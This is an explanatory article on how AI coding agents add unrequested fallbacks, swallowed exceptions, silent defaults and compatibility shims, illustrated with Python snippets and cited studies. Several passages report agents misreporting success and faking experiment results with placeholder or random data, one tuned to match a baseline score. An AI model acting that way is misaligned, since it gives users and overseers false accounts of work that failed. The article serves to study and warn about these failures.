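# Unrequested fallbacks and error swallowing in code written by AI agents

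## What is an unrequested fallback?

An unrequested fallback is code that an AI model adds, without being asked, to keep a program running when something fails. The code may discard an error, make up a missing value, switch to a simpler method or keep an outdated interface working. Strictly speaking, only switching to a simpler method is a fallback, but the other kinds are grouped with it because they also hide failures.

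Take a short request: "read the settings file and return the timeout". A timeout is the number of seconds a program waits for another computer to answer before it gives up, and somebody has written that number into a file. In the programming language Python, three lines are enough:

```python
def read_timeout(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return json.load(f)["timeout"]
```

The first line names a function (a reusable piece of code) and its one input, `path`, which is the file's location. The second line opens the file. The third converts its text into labelled values and returns the one labelled `timeout`. If the file is missing, the second line fails and the program stops with an error that names the file. Programmers call this failing fast, which means stopping with a clear error at the point where something first goes wrong.

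Here is another answer to the same request:

```python
def read_timeout(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)["timeout"]
    except Exception:
        return 30
```

The word `try` marks the lines to attempt, and the lines under `except Exception` run if the attempt fails for almost any reason. If the file is missing, this version returns 30 and the program continues. That 30 looks the same as a 30 that somebody chose. The function also returns 30 if the file contains a 5 but has a stray comma that makes it unreadable, or if the programmer misspelled `json` in the fourth line.

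### Exceptions, stack traces and error handlers

When `open` cannot find the file, Python raises an exception. Runestone Academy's *What is an exception?*, a textbook chapter, defines an exception as a signal that a condition has occurred that the program's normal flow can't easily handle. An exception stops the program unless some code handles it.

That code does not have to sit where the failure happened. Suppose a function called `connect` needs the timeout and calls `read_timeout` to get it. When the exception arises and `read_timeout` has no handler for it, `read_timeout` ends at once and the exception passes up to the line in `connect` that made the call. If `connect` has no suitable handler either, it ends too, and O’Reilly's *Exception Propagation* describes the process repeating, function by function, until it reaches a handler or runs out of callers. In the second case Python prints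 something like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "app.py", line 11, in <module>
    connect()
  File "app.py", line 8, in connect
    timeout = read_timeout("settings.json")
  File "app.py", line 4, in read_timeout
    with open(path) as f:
FileNotFoundError: [Errno 2] No such file or directory: 'settings.json'
```

This is a stack trace, which Python calls a traceback. It shows where the error arose and the calls that led there. It is easiest to read from the bottom. The last line gives the exception type and the missing file, and the entries above it lead back from `read_timeout` through `connect` to the line that made the first call.

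An error handler is code that runs when an exception occurs, such as the `except` part of the six-line version. A handler normally names the type of exception it handles. An exception of any other type passes to the next handler further out, according to *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial. The name `Exception` is a wildcard that matches almost everything except a few signals, such as the one a user sends by pressing Control-C to stop the program. A handler that uses it is called a broad catch, because it catches failures its author never foresaw as well as the expected ones. *Errors and Exceptions* advises programmers to name types as specifically as they can and to let unexpected exceptions through.

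The three-line version lets `connect`, or whatever called `connect`, handle the error, and there may be a way to ask the user for the right file there. In the six-line version, the exception is gone by the time `connect` gets a return value, so no code further up can respond to it.

### Coding agents, pull requests and review

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase (all the files that make up a program), edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. The programmer Simon Willison describes coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that tools then run or test in a loop. A coding agent differs from a chatbot in how much it does before a person looks. Anthropic's *Best practices*, its guide to the agent Claude Code, says users can watch the agent, redirect it or "step away entirely" while it works.

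A user who has stepped away may first see the code in a pull request, a set of proposed changes that another programmer or AI model reviews before they join the main codebase. The reviewer reads the added and removed lines, then approves the changes or asks for corrections. A reviewer of the second `read_timeout` would see six new lines, including three that the user didn't request: `try`, `except Exception` and `return 30`.

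### Four forms

Code swallows an error when it catches an exception and continues running without correcting the problem or reporting it to anyone who could fix it.

```python
try:
    save_invoice(invoice)
except Exception:
    pass
```

`pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing. If the disk is full, the program does not save the invoice, and the next line runs as though it had. The habit is much older than coding agents. Palermo (2006), in *Hiding errors is evil*, described its effect on users, who move on after the code returns, though it later emerges that the work never happened. A handler that fixes the problem is different. In one example from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Java coding standard, the handler for a missing file prompts the user for another file until it gets a valid one.

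**The silent default.** Here the program uses a made-up value, without notice, in place of a real one that is missing.

```python
price = prices.get(item, 0)
total = price * quantity
```

The first line looks up an item in a price list and uses 0 if the item is missing, which makes the customer's total 0 as well. If the line used `prices[item]` instead, a missing item would raise an exception. The version with `get` never raises one. Because this kind of silent default needs no `try` or `except`, searching for those words won't find it. Palermo counted this as returning a "magic value" instead of the error, a separate category from swallowing.

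A default can also stand for two different situations. Atomic Object's *Error Handling vs. Hiding Errors* describes a function that looks up a user by email address and returns an empty value both when no such user exists and when the database query fails. The calling code can't distinguish the two cases, and if it treats a failed query as a missing user, it may create a duplicate account.

A fallback is a second way of producing a result, used when the intended way fails. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon Web Services, defines it as using "a different mechanism to achieve the same result".

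```python
try:
    groups = group_by_topic(pages)
except Exception:
    groups = group_by_first_letter(pages)
```

The snippet follows a case from the software engineer Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*. He was building a system to sort the pages of a wiki by topic with the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network of links. He writes that an agent given such a task will usually add a simpler path in case the algorithm fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Both paths produce groups of pages, so someone looking at the groups may not know which path ran. His other examples include a spam detector that falls back to a basic keyword check, and an app that gives a fixed, pre-written response when its request to an AI model fails. The last example is close to a silent default, which ignores the real input instead of doing some work on it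 as a fallback path does. The border between the two forms is not sharp. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its coding models, uses the term "success-shaped fallbacks", which fits both forms.

**The compatibility shim.** A shim keeps an old name, format or interface working after something new has replaced it. Suppose the user asked the agent to rename the function `get_user` to `fetch_account`, and the agent did so but also left this behind:

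```python
def get_user(user_id):
    return fetch_account(user_id)
```

The shim lets code that still uses the old name call the new function. Unlike the other three snippets, this one gives the right answer when the agent writes it, but it hides any line the agent forgot to update. Without the shim, such a line would raise an error as soon as it ran, and somebody would fix it.

None of the four snippets writes to a log, the record a program keeps for the people who maintain it. The snippets lose different information, so what a log entry could have preserved also differs.

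| Form | What disappears | What a log entry could have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed error | The fact that a step failed | The type of the error and its stack trace |
| Silent default | The difference between a real value and a missing one | Which value was missing |
| Fallback code path | Which method produced the result | That the second method ran, and why |
| Compatibility shim | The error that would expose outdated code | Which code still uses the old name |

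### What makes it unrequested

Code is unrequested when the user did not ask for it and what they did ask for works without it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for the company's models, uses almost the same test in a sample instruction that limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary".

Suppose the user had written "read the settings file and return the timeout, or 30 if there is no file". The agent should then write a handler, but only for a missing file, so the matching code is `except FileNotFoundError`. A handler can also be only partly requested: if the agent writes `except Exception`, the function also returns 30 when the file exists but is damaged, which nobody asked for. Requests can also come from somewhere other than the latest message. For example, OpenAI's Codex agent reads a project's standing instructions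 from files named AGENTS.md, and a rule there about missing settings would count as a request.

In other tasks the user never mentions errors and the code still needs a handler. Python's tutorial has a program that keeps asking for a number until the user types a valid one. A print shop's version might look like this:

```python
while True:
    answer = input("How many copies? ")
    try:
        copies = int(answer)
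        break
    except ValueError:
        print("Please type a whole number.")
```

`int` converts the typed text to a whole number and raises a `ValueError` if it can't. `break` leaves the loop once the conversion succeeds. Without the handler, the first typing mistake would end the program instead of making it ask again, so the handler is part of the task even though the user didn't explicitly ask for it.

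The original `return 30` meets neither condition. The user did not mention a default, and the three-line version does everything the request described. The user asked for the timeout in the file. When there is no file, there is no such number, and the agent invented 30. One could argue that a function meant to return a timeout only works if it always returns one, but making it always return something is a different task from the one the user set.

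Some requests are too vague for the definition to settle whether a fallback was requested. A user who writes "Make this robust" is asking for some kind of error handling but hasn't said whether the program should stop, try again or substitute a value, so two reasonable programmers could interpret the request in opposite ways.

The definition also does not depend on how likely the failure is. In a sample instruction, Anthropic tells the model not to add error handling or fallbacks "for scenarios that can't happen". A settings file can go missing, so a handler for that case might comply with this instruction and still be unrequested. Some unrequested fallbacks are sound engineering; "unrequested" means only that the user did not choose them. *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004), a list of design maxims for the language, states the general principle: "Errors should never pass silently. Unless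 explicitly silenced." An agent's `except Exception: pass` silences errors explicitly in the code, but the user may not know that it is there.

### Logging, retrying and re-raising

Three common ways of dealing with an exception look similar to swallowing it. One is to log the error and continue:

```python
try:
    save_invoice(invoice)
except Exception:
    log.warning("could not save invoice")
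return "ok"
```

Definitions of swallowing differ on this case. AWS's *Catch and swallow exception*, which describes an automated code check, defines an exception as swallowed only if the code neither logs it nor raises it again, so the snippet would pass. Parris (2026) uses a very similar snippet as an example of concealed failure in *AIRA*, a framework for auditing AI-written code. Parris's test is "failure truthfulness", which requires a system's observable outputs to show accurately whether it has succeeded or failed internally. The snippet logs the error accurately but returns a false "ok", so a person who reads the log can find out what happened, but the code that called the function can't. Logging and continuing is therefore better than swallowing for maintainers who read the log, but no better for the rest of the program.

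Retrying means performing the failed operation again, at once or after a pause. AWS separates it from failover, which performs the same operation against another copy of the service, and from fallback, which changes the method. A retry that succeeds delivers the result the user wanted. Python has no way to resume at the line that failed, as an older edition of its reference manual, Python's *Exceptions*, explains. A handler can only run the code again from the top, so programmers usually write a retry as a loop:

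```python
def fetch_report(url):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(url)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
```

This loop makes up to three attempts. If the third fails, the function reaches its end and Python returns `None`, its value for "nothing", so the retry becomes a silent default that is easy to miss. A sound version lets the last exception through. Even a successful retry can hide a problem. Atomic Object points out that an operation that fails three times and succeeds on the fourth may be an early sign of an outage, and that the team may want a record of it.

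Re-raising with added context does the opposite of swallowing. The handler catches the exception, attaches what it knows and sends the error on its way:

```python
except FileNotFoundError as err:
    raise RuntimeError("Cannot connect: no settings file") from err
```

The words `from err` link the new exception to the original one. If nothing further up handles the new exception, Python prints both stack traces, with a line between them identifying the first exception as the direct cause of the second. Atomic Object recommends that each layer of a program add its own context this way. The final message might then show that a shipment failed because the program could not load the order, and that the order could not be loaded because the database refused the connection. The program still stops, and whoever repairs it has more information than the original error contained.

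## How does a swallowed error make a bug harder to find?

Debugging usually works back from a symptom to its cause. When a program crashes, the stack trace connects the two. If code swallows the error instead, the program continues with a missing or made-up result, and the symptom may not appear until weeks later, in a part of the program that works correctly.

### From a failed lookup to a wrong total

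Here is an invented example. A company runs a program every night that adds up the day's invoices in euros. Some invoices are in dollars, so the program gets exchange rates from an online service. A coding agent wrote this part:

```python
def rate_to_euros(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 1.0

total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    total = total + invoice.amount * rate_to_euros(invoice.currency)
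```

The function `rate_to_euros` requests the value in euros of one unit of a currency from the service, and returns 1.0 if the request fails. The last three lines compute the total by multiplying each invoice amount by its rate and adding the results.

One night the company's subscription to the service expires. `fetch_rate` raises an exception with a type (`HTTPError`), a message ("subscription expired") and a stack trace that leads to the failed request. The handler doesn't store or print any of these, so they are lost when it finishes.

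The function then returns 1.0. Python can multiply by 1.0 as easily as by a real rate, so nothing fails at the next step. 1.0 is even the correct rate for invoices that are already in euros. For dollars, the true rate that night is 0.90. The company has 600 euro invoices averaging 500 euros and 400 dollar invoices averaging 500 dollars, which gives these totals:

| | With the true rates | With the default of 1.0 |
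|---|---|---|
| 600 euro invoices | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| 400 dollar invoices ($200,000) | €180,000 | €200,000 |
| Reported total | €480,000 | €500,000 |

The report is 20,000 euros too high, or about 4%. If sales normally vary by more than that from night to night, nobody has a reason to question the total. After 30 such nights, the errors add up to 600,000 euros, and there is still nothing in the log.

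Eventually someone in the accounts department notices that the bank has received less money than the reports show the company earned. The obvious explanations are late payments, duplicate invoices and refunds. A programmer who suspects the exchange rates still has to work out what went wrong with them, and if somebody has renewed the subscription by then, the code will work when the programmer tries it. The old reports also need correcting, but if the service failed only on some nights, no record shows which ones.

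Without the handler, the program would have crashed on the first night, with "subscription expired" as the last line of the stack trace. The report would have been missing in the morning and would have arrived a few hours late.

How long the bug goes unnoticed depends partly on the default. If the agent had chosen 0, the night's total would have been 0 and somebody would have asked about it the next day. If it had chosen `None`, the program would have crashed, because Python can't multiply a number by `None`. But the stack trace would have pointed to the multiplication, which is correct, instead of the failed request. A default of 1.0 is harder to notice than either because it is close to the true rate. It would be much easier to notice if the company billed in Japanese yen, which are worth less than a cent each.

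### Cases from working systems

Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes a small example from a real website built with the help of Claude Code. A feature that notifies search engines when a page changes reported how many pages it had submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the search service was rejecting every one. Leth found this only while looking for something else, and later counted three features from the same quarter that reported success without checking for it.

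*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something failed while all the automatic checks reported that everything was fine. They occurred in Wu's personal assistant, a system of about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which call AI models, that Wu develops with Claude as a coding agent. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person discovered the problem by noticing something wrong in the assistant's output.

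These figures describe a single system, and Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves. Only five of the 22 incidents fall into Wu's category for swallowed or weakened errors, and those lasted hours or days. The figures also leave out failures nobody has noticed yet.

The 60-day case shows how one hidden error can conceal another. A backup to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied it access. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access and returned empty output, which was recorded as normal in the diagnosis. Wu went through six wrong explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log.

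An error can also lose its content gradually. One of the assistant's daily summaries failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. The assistant had used up its free quota with a backup AI provider. The provider's response included this information, but the error then passed through three programs, and each removed some of the detail. None of them swallowed the error completely, but the message that reached Wu was useless for fixing the problem.

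One incident began when a malformed character in a piece of text caused a request to fail. A badly placed logging command then wrote the error messages into the file where the next step expected its data. That step was an AI model that looked for themes across Wu's notes. From the error messages, it wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the assistant delivered as a routine report. As in the invoice example, the later step processed whatever it received, but a language model can turn almost any input into something readable, so a crash was even less likely.

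### Misspelled names and other programming mistakes

A misspelled name in Python raises an exception, just as a missing file or a broken connection does. Python doesn't check that a name exists until it runs the line that uses it, and it then raises a `NameError`. A broad catch handles this error in the same way as a network failure.

Zadka, in *Idioms and Anti-Idioms in Python*, an older guide from the language's official documentation, has a short example:

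```python
try:
    foo = opne("file")
except:
    sys.exit("could not open file!")
```

The second line misspells `open`. An `except` with no type catches everything, including the error this causes, and `sys.exit` then stops the program with the wrong message. Whoever reads it will check a file that has no problem. Zadka corrects this by writing `except IOError`, which catches only failures in reading or writing. The error from the misspelling is no longer caught, and Python prints a stack trace that shows the misspelled name.

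If the handler contains a fallback, there may be no message at all. Columbia CTL's *A Reminder Not to Use Bare except Statements in Python* describes code that a CTL programmer wrote by hand in 2015. The code was meant to update a database record or, if anything went wrong, delete it and create a new one. The programmer called `create_or_update`, but the method in Django, the web framework they were using, is named `update_or_create`. The update therefore failed every time, and the program deleted and recreated the record instead.

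The fallback worked well enough that nobody noticed the wrong name until the fallback hit a database error. The programmer remembered writing the handler to be cautious, and concluded that without it the project's tests would have caught the wrong name quickly.

Automated editing can repeat such a mistake many times. In one of Wu's incidents, a tool inserted the same new check into eight scripts but left out the `import` line that the check needed. All eight raised a `NameError`, but a handler in each script skipped the check when it failed, so the check never ran in any of them.

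The same thing could happen in the invoice program. If the agent had misspelled `fetch_rate`, the program would never have contacted the service, and every rate would have been 1.0 from the first night. A developer who tested it on a single euro invoice would still have seen the right answer.

A program sometimes needs a broad catch, for example to record every failure in one place. According to the Python documentation, the most common pattern in that case is to print or log the exception and then re-raise it.

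### Experiments that measure the wrong thing

Fallbacks can make the results of a prototype meaningless. Goedecke's wiki project, for example, was meant to group pages by topic with the Louvain method. People who use agents for this kind of work typically don't read the code line by line. They run it, look at the results or a score, and ask for changes. If the code sometimes falls back to grouping pages alphabetically, the score reflects a mixture of two methods. Goedecke finds fallbacks merely annoying in changes to an existing product, because a developer can remove them before opening a pull request.

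The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the new method's average score on the inputs it handles, *b* the fallback's average score on the remaining inputs, and *f* the share of inputs that go to the fallback. Then:

```
measured score = (1 - f) × a + f × b
```

Suppose the new method scores 0.9 on the inputs it handles but fails on half of all inputs, and those go to a fallback that scores 0.7. The measured score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. If the developer already has a method that scores 0.85, they will probably drop the new one. That would be a mistake if the new method could also score 0.9 on the inputs where it fails, which might take only a small repair.

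The measured score differs from the new method's own score by *f* × (*a* − *b*), which is 0.1 here. But if the new method scores only 0.5, the same fallback raises the measured score to 0.6 and makes a bad idea look better than it is. If every input goes to the fallback, the developer sees 0.7 and may spend days adjusting a method that has never run.

Even when the new method runs on some inputs, the fallback hides part of any improvement. If half the inputs fall back, raising the method's score from 0.90 to 0.94 raises the measured score only from 0.80 to 0.82, which is easy to mistake for noise.

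A developer who knows *f* and *b* can calculate *a*. Without them, a score of 0.8 could come from a method that never fails and scores 0.8, or from one that fails on two thirds of the inputs and scores perfectly on the rest. Counting how many times the fallback runs would be enough to distinguish these cases.

Some agents have replaced the data in an experiment as well as the method. *MLR-Bench* (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI judge with access to the code found that the results reported for eight of them came from synthetic or placeholder data. The agent's logs showed that this often happened after the real experiment had failed to run, for example because of a missing library. It happened even when the agent had been told not to fabricate results. Human reviewers, who mainly read the finished papers, caught some cases because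 the numbers were implausible. In one paper, random guessing scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate. But *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) includes a similar, more recent case. An agent had to test a model on a particular dataset and found that PyTorch, a machine-learning library it needed, froze whenever the program tried to load it. The agent wrote that it would create a solution that "doesn't use PyTorch at all, but still meets the requirements". It then generated random numbers in place of the dataset and centred the target values on 0.065, the error score of the existing method used for comparison. The result looked like a normal score for the task but contained no information about the model or the data. The benchmark classifies this as specification gaming, which means meeting a task's stated requirements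 in a way that defeats its purpose.

### Evidence from systems written by people

The most thorough evidence of how much harm bad error handling does in practice is older than coding agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The study examined the reports, logs and source code for a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

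In 44 of those 48 cases, or 92%, the program had detected an error that it could have survived, and then handled it wrongly. Among the failures that weren't catastrophic, only 25% involved wrong error handling. The catastrophic cases break down as follows:

| What was wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many types of exception and shut the system down | 8% |
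| The handler was unfinished, with a comment such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Another mistake, which any test that ran the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| A complex mistake that was hard to foresee | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

Yuan and colleagues call the mistakes in the top three rows trivial because a reviewer could spot them without knowing how the system works. These mistakes account for 35% of the catastrophic failures. The 25% for ignored errors corresponds most closely to swallowing. The 92% covers every kind of wrong handling, including the opposite mistake of shutting down unnecessarily.

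One of the ignored errors destroyed data in HBase. When a table grows too large, HBase splits it into smaller pieces. Translated from Java into Python, the code looked roughly like this:

```python
try:
    split(region)
except Exception:
    log.error("split failed")
```

In the failure Yuan and colleagues describe, HBase removed its record of the old piece before the split failed. The handler logged the failure and carried on, so the system had no record of the old piece and no new pieces to replace it. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

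This handler wrote to the log, as did all but one of the others in the "ignored" group. Logging helped people diagnose these failures afterwards but did not prevent them. The relevant line could still be hard to find. When the researchers reproduced 73 of the failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages.

Yuan and colleagues also built a tool, Aspirator, that searches code for the three trivial mistakes. In nine systems, it found 121 bugs and 379 questionable handlers, and raised 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of these findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

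Some handlers were empty because a programmer had believed that the error was impossible. One in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen". The code inside the `try` created a time range that ended one unit after it started, and it would raise an exception if the end came before the start. This could happen because the start time was stored in a fixed amount of space, and adding one to the largest number that fits produces a negative number. According to Yuan and colleagues, swallowing the resulting exception could have led to data loss.

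These percentages may not apply directly to code from AI agents. Four of the five systems are written in Java, which requires programmers to deal with certain exceptions before the program will compile, and some programmers write an empty handler just to satisfy that rule. The researchers found five such handlers in Aspirator itself. Python has no such rule, so an empty handler in Python must have another cause. The study also covered only failures, so it can't show how often error handling worked.

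It probably provides the least evidence about cases like the invoice program. Of the 198 failures, 44 showed up as incorrect results, and only one of those was catastrophic. Most of the catastrophic failures were crashes, frozen systems or lost data, which users are likely to report, but they might never have reported a total that was 4% too high.

### The case for failing fast

Among the systems that Yuan and colleagues checked, Cassandra had the fewest bugs per error handler. Its developers let most exceptions pass up through the calling functions and handled them near the top. Only 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. This fits the idea that passing errors up is safer than handling them on the spot, but Cassandra also has no central computer that the others depend on, so it may be harder to bring down regardless of how it handles errors.

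In *Fail Fast*, a 2004 article in IEEE Software, Shore argues that software that automatically works around errors fails later in mysterious ways. Many people recommend writing software this way, but according to Shore, software that fails immediately and visibly ends up more robust and has fewer defects.

A program can become more robust by stopping more often, because most of the stopping happens early. If a missing settings file crashes the program on the developer's own computer, the developer fixes it that afternoon. But if the program uses a default instead, the same mistake can reach users.

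*Fail Fast, Fail Often*, from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, applies a similar argument to large systems built in layers. The lab recommends that each layer define clearly how it can fail and then fail whenever it needs to. For example, a function that copies a file to another computer should not keep trying for an hour before it gives up. The code that called the function may be able to use a different computer that would do just as well, but it can't switch until the function reports the failure.

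Failing fast has its own costs. Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, published an objection from a reader, Dave Kipfer. If a settings file lacks several values and the program stops at the first one, the user has to fix that value and run the program again to learn about the next. Kipfer wanted a middle ground. One solution is to check all the settings at the start:

```python
missing = [name for name in REQUIRED if name not in settings]
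if missing:
    raise ValueError(f"Missing settings: {missing}")
```

The first line lists every missing required setting. If there are any, the last line stops the program with an error that names them all. The program still fails before it does any work, but the user can fix all the missing settings at once.

An error can also stop too much of a system. In one of the HDFS failures that Yuan and colleagues examined, the developers wanted a storage computer to shut down if its software version didn't match the central computer's. But they wrote a broad catch around the registration step, so other errors there also caused a shutdown. When a brief glitch in the central computer made registration fail, every storage computer in the cluster shut down. The developers fixed this by handling the glitch separately and retrying. So it matters how much of a system stops as well as how soon. In the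 invoice example, the nightly report should stop when it has no exchange rates, but the company's website should keep running.

### Security checks that fail open

A swallowed error is more dangerous when the code that failed was protecting something.

```python
def may_read(user, document):
    try:
        return permissions.check(user, document)
    except Exception:
        return True
```

This function asks a permission system whether a user may read a document. If the permission system fails, the function returns `True` and anyone can read any document. Security specialists call this failing open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as responding to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. Its examples include choosing the weakest form of encryption and applying the most permissive access rules. According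 to MITRE, developers usually do this to keep the product working and so reduce maintenance and support costs. MITRE lists one result as administrators believing they have protection when they don't.

An attacker may also be able to cause the failure on purpose. MITRE describes network switches, which normally send data only to the intended computer. A switch keeps a table of where each computer is connected, and an attacker can fill it with false entries. Some switches then send all data to every connected computer, including the attacker's.

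OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of the ten most critical security risks for web applications, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the latest edition. The category covers 24 types of weakness, including failing open. A recent case involved OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Wu's assistant is connected to. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a user could install an untrusted plugin even though its security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low and knows of no public method for exploiting the flaw.

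The alternative is to fail closed, which in `may_read` means returning `False` or letting the exception through. Returning `False` still hides the cause, because the user can't tell a broken permission system from a real refusal. But people who lose access to their own documents will complain, usually within hours, while people who can read documents they shouldn't see have much less reason to report it.

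## What happens when an agent keeps the old code path alive?

A compatibility shim can hide a mistake even when nothing in the program fails. Suppose a company's settings files contain lines such as `"timeout": 60`. The name doesn't give the unit, and new programmers keep asking whether it means seconds or milliseconds, so a user tells a coding agent to rename `timeout` to `timeout_seconds` everywhere. Once every file has the new name, the code only needs this:

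```python
def read_timeout(settings):
    return settings["timeout_seconds"]
```

The agent writes this instead:

```python
def read_timeout(settings):
    if "timeout_seconds" in settings:
        return settings["timeout_seconds"]
    if "timeout" in settings:
        return settings["timeout"]
    return 30
```

Here `settings` holds the labelled values from a file. The second and third lines return the value under the new name if there is one. The next two do the same for the old name, and the last line silently returns 30 if the file has neither. The user asked for one name and did not ask for a default.

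### The file that nobody finds

The agent updates five of the company's six settings files but misses the one for the nightly backup because its search skipped that folder. That file sets a timeout of 600 seconds because the backup server is slow.

With the two-line function, the backup would stop on the first night with `KeyError: 'timeout_seconds'`, Python's error for a missing label, and somebody would correct the file. With the shim, the backup works, which is better for the company that night, but nobody learns that the rename is incomplete.

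A year later, a programmer tidying the code sees the two lines for the old name, assumes nothing needs them and deletes them. The backup file still has only the old name, so the function reaches its last line and returns 30. The backup program now gives up on the slow server after 30 seconds instead of 600. Its error message will report that the server didn't answer in time, with no hint of the renamed setting.

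### Two names with different values

When both names work, one file can contain both:

```
{"timeout": 5, "timeout_seconds": 60}
```

An employee who wants the program to wait 10 seconds might change `timeout`, the name they remember. The function will still return 60, because it does so before it checks the old name. If another part of the program still reads `settings["timeout"]` directly, that part will wait 10 seconds, and the program will have two different timeouts.

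The two values can also come from different files. Many programs combine a shared settings file with a local one for each machine:

```python
settings = {**shared, **local}
```

This line copies the shared values and then the local ones, so a local value replaces a shared value of the same name. Suppose the shared file sets the timeout to 60 and one machine's local file sets it to 5. If the agent renames the setting only in the shared file, the names no longer match and both values are kept. `read_timeout` then returns 60, ignoring the local value without raising an error.

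The two-line function would return 60 here as well, so leaving out the shim doesn't always expose a missed file. Rejecting the old name does:

```python
if "timeout" in settings:
    raise ValueError("Rename 'timeout' to 'timeout_seconds'")
```

This check is as short as the agent's two lines for the old name, but if the old name is still there, the program stops instead of using it.

### How the combinations multiply

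Each shim also adds to the number of ways the program can run. A setting that can have its old name or its new one makes two configurations. Three such settings make eight, and *n* independent ones make 2ⁿ. If a file can also contain both names or neither, each setting has four states instead of two.

| Settings with two names | Old or new name | Old, new, both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
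| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

A team needs to test combinations of settings only when the settings affect each other. For example, the timeout and the number of retries together determine how long a program waits before it gives up. If both also have an old name, a customer's file may use the new name for the timeout and the old name for the retry count, and tests that use only the new names will miss that combination. Deleting one shim halves the number in the middle column.

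### Other forms

Shims also appear in function names, type definitions and saved data. In the table, a type defines a kind of data, such as an invoice, and a parameter is a named input to a function.

| Form | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper under the old name | `get_user` only calls `fetch_account` | Programmers keep writing new code with the old name |
| Re-exported type | The agent moves `Invoice` to a new file, and the old file passes it on | Readers may edit the old file, which no longer contains the definition |
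| Duplicate parameter | `connect(timeout=5, timeout_seconds=60)` | A caller can supply two different values |
| "Legacy" branch | `if legacy_mode:` runs the previous calculation | Somebody fixes a bug in one calculation but not the other |
| Dual data format | The program saves each order in the old format and the new one | The two copies disagree |

### Why public libraries need shims

The case for shims is strongest when developers can't see who uses their code. Suppose `timeout` is a parameter in a public library, which other people download and call from their own programs. Thousands of those programs may contain `connect(timeout=5)`, and the library's maintainers can't edit them. Digital Seams' *Is backward compatibility even possible?* points out that, for these callers, renaming the parameter is a kind of deletion. Changing a default value or requiring an input that used to be optional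 also breaks callers.

Changing an interface can break callers even when the change affects only behavior that was never promised. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. Those behaviors can include its speed, or a bug that callers have learned to work around, so even a harmless-looking bug fix can break somebody's program.

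The extra work also falls on the wrong people. If a new name saves a library's maintainers an hour but takes each of 3,000 users ten minutes to adopt, the users lose 500 hours in total. Some may not notice the change until their own customers complain.

*Refactoring the SIXTE simulator* (2026) describes the restructuring of a program that simulates future X-ray telescopes. The developers moved the whole program from C to C++ but required its output files to stay compatible, because users often process them with their own scripts. The team built a large set of tests to check this. The developers could therefore replace almost everything inside the program, and they kept the old format only where code they couldn't see relied on it.

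Most libraries don't keep old names forever. They deprecate them, which means announcing that a name will disappear and keeping it working for a while so that callers have time to change. A deprecated function gives a warning each time a program uses it:

```python
def get_user(user_id):
    warnings.warn("Use fetch_account instead", FutureWarning)
    return fetch_account(user_id)
```

The second line prints a message for whoever runs the program, and the third does the work. Jobmon, a system for managing large batches of computing jobs, handles its old commands this way in *client.cli.legacy*. Each old command prints a warning and then runs its replacement. The old commands are all in that one module, with a list that maps them to their replacements, so a maintainer can later remove them together.

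Even justified shims are a burden. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers observes that maintainers learn from user complaints that they have broken something, but users can also force them to keep compatibility they don't want.

### When every caller is in the same repository

A repository is the store that holds a project's files and their history. If all the code that uses a name is in one repository, the agent can find it in seconds:

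```
grep -rnw "timeout" .
```

This command lists every line that contains `timeout` as a separate word, with its file and line number. The `w` excludes longer names such as `timeout_seconds`. After a complete rename, the only lines left should be comments and unrelated uses of the word. If the agent adds its shim, the search will always find the old name there, so the agent hasn't met the user's request to rename the setting everywhere.

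The agent can see the callers and edit them in the same pull request, so the reasons for keeping an old name working in a public library don't apply here. Nobody needs a warning or a waiting period. A user who wants the old name to keep working can ask for that.

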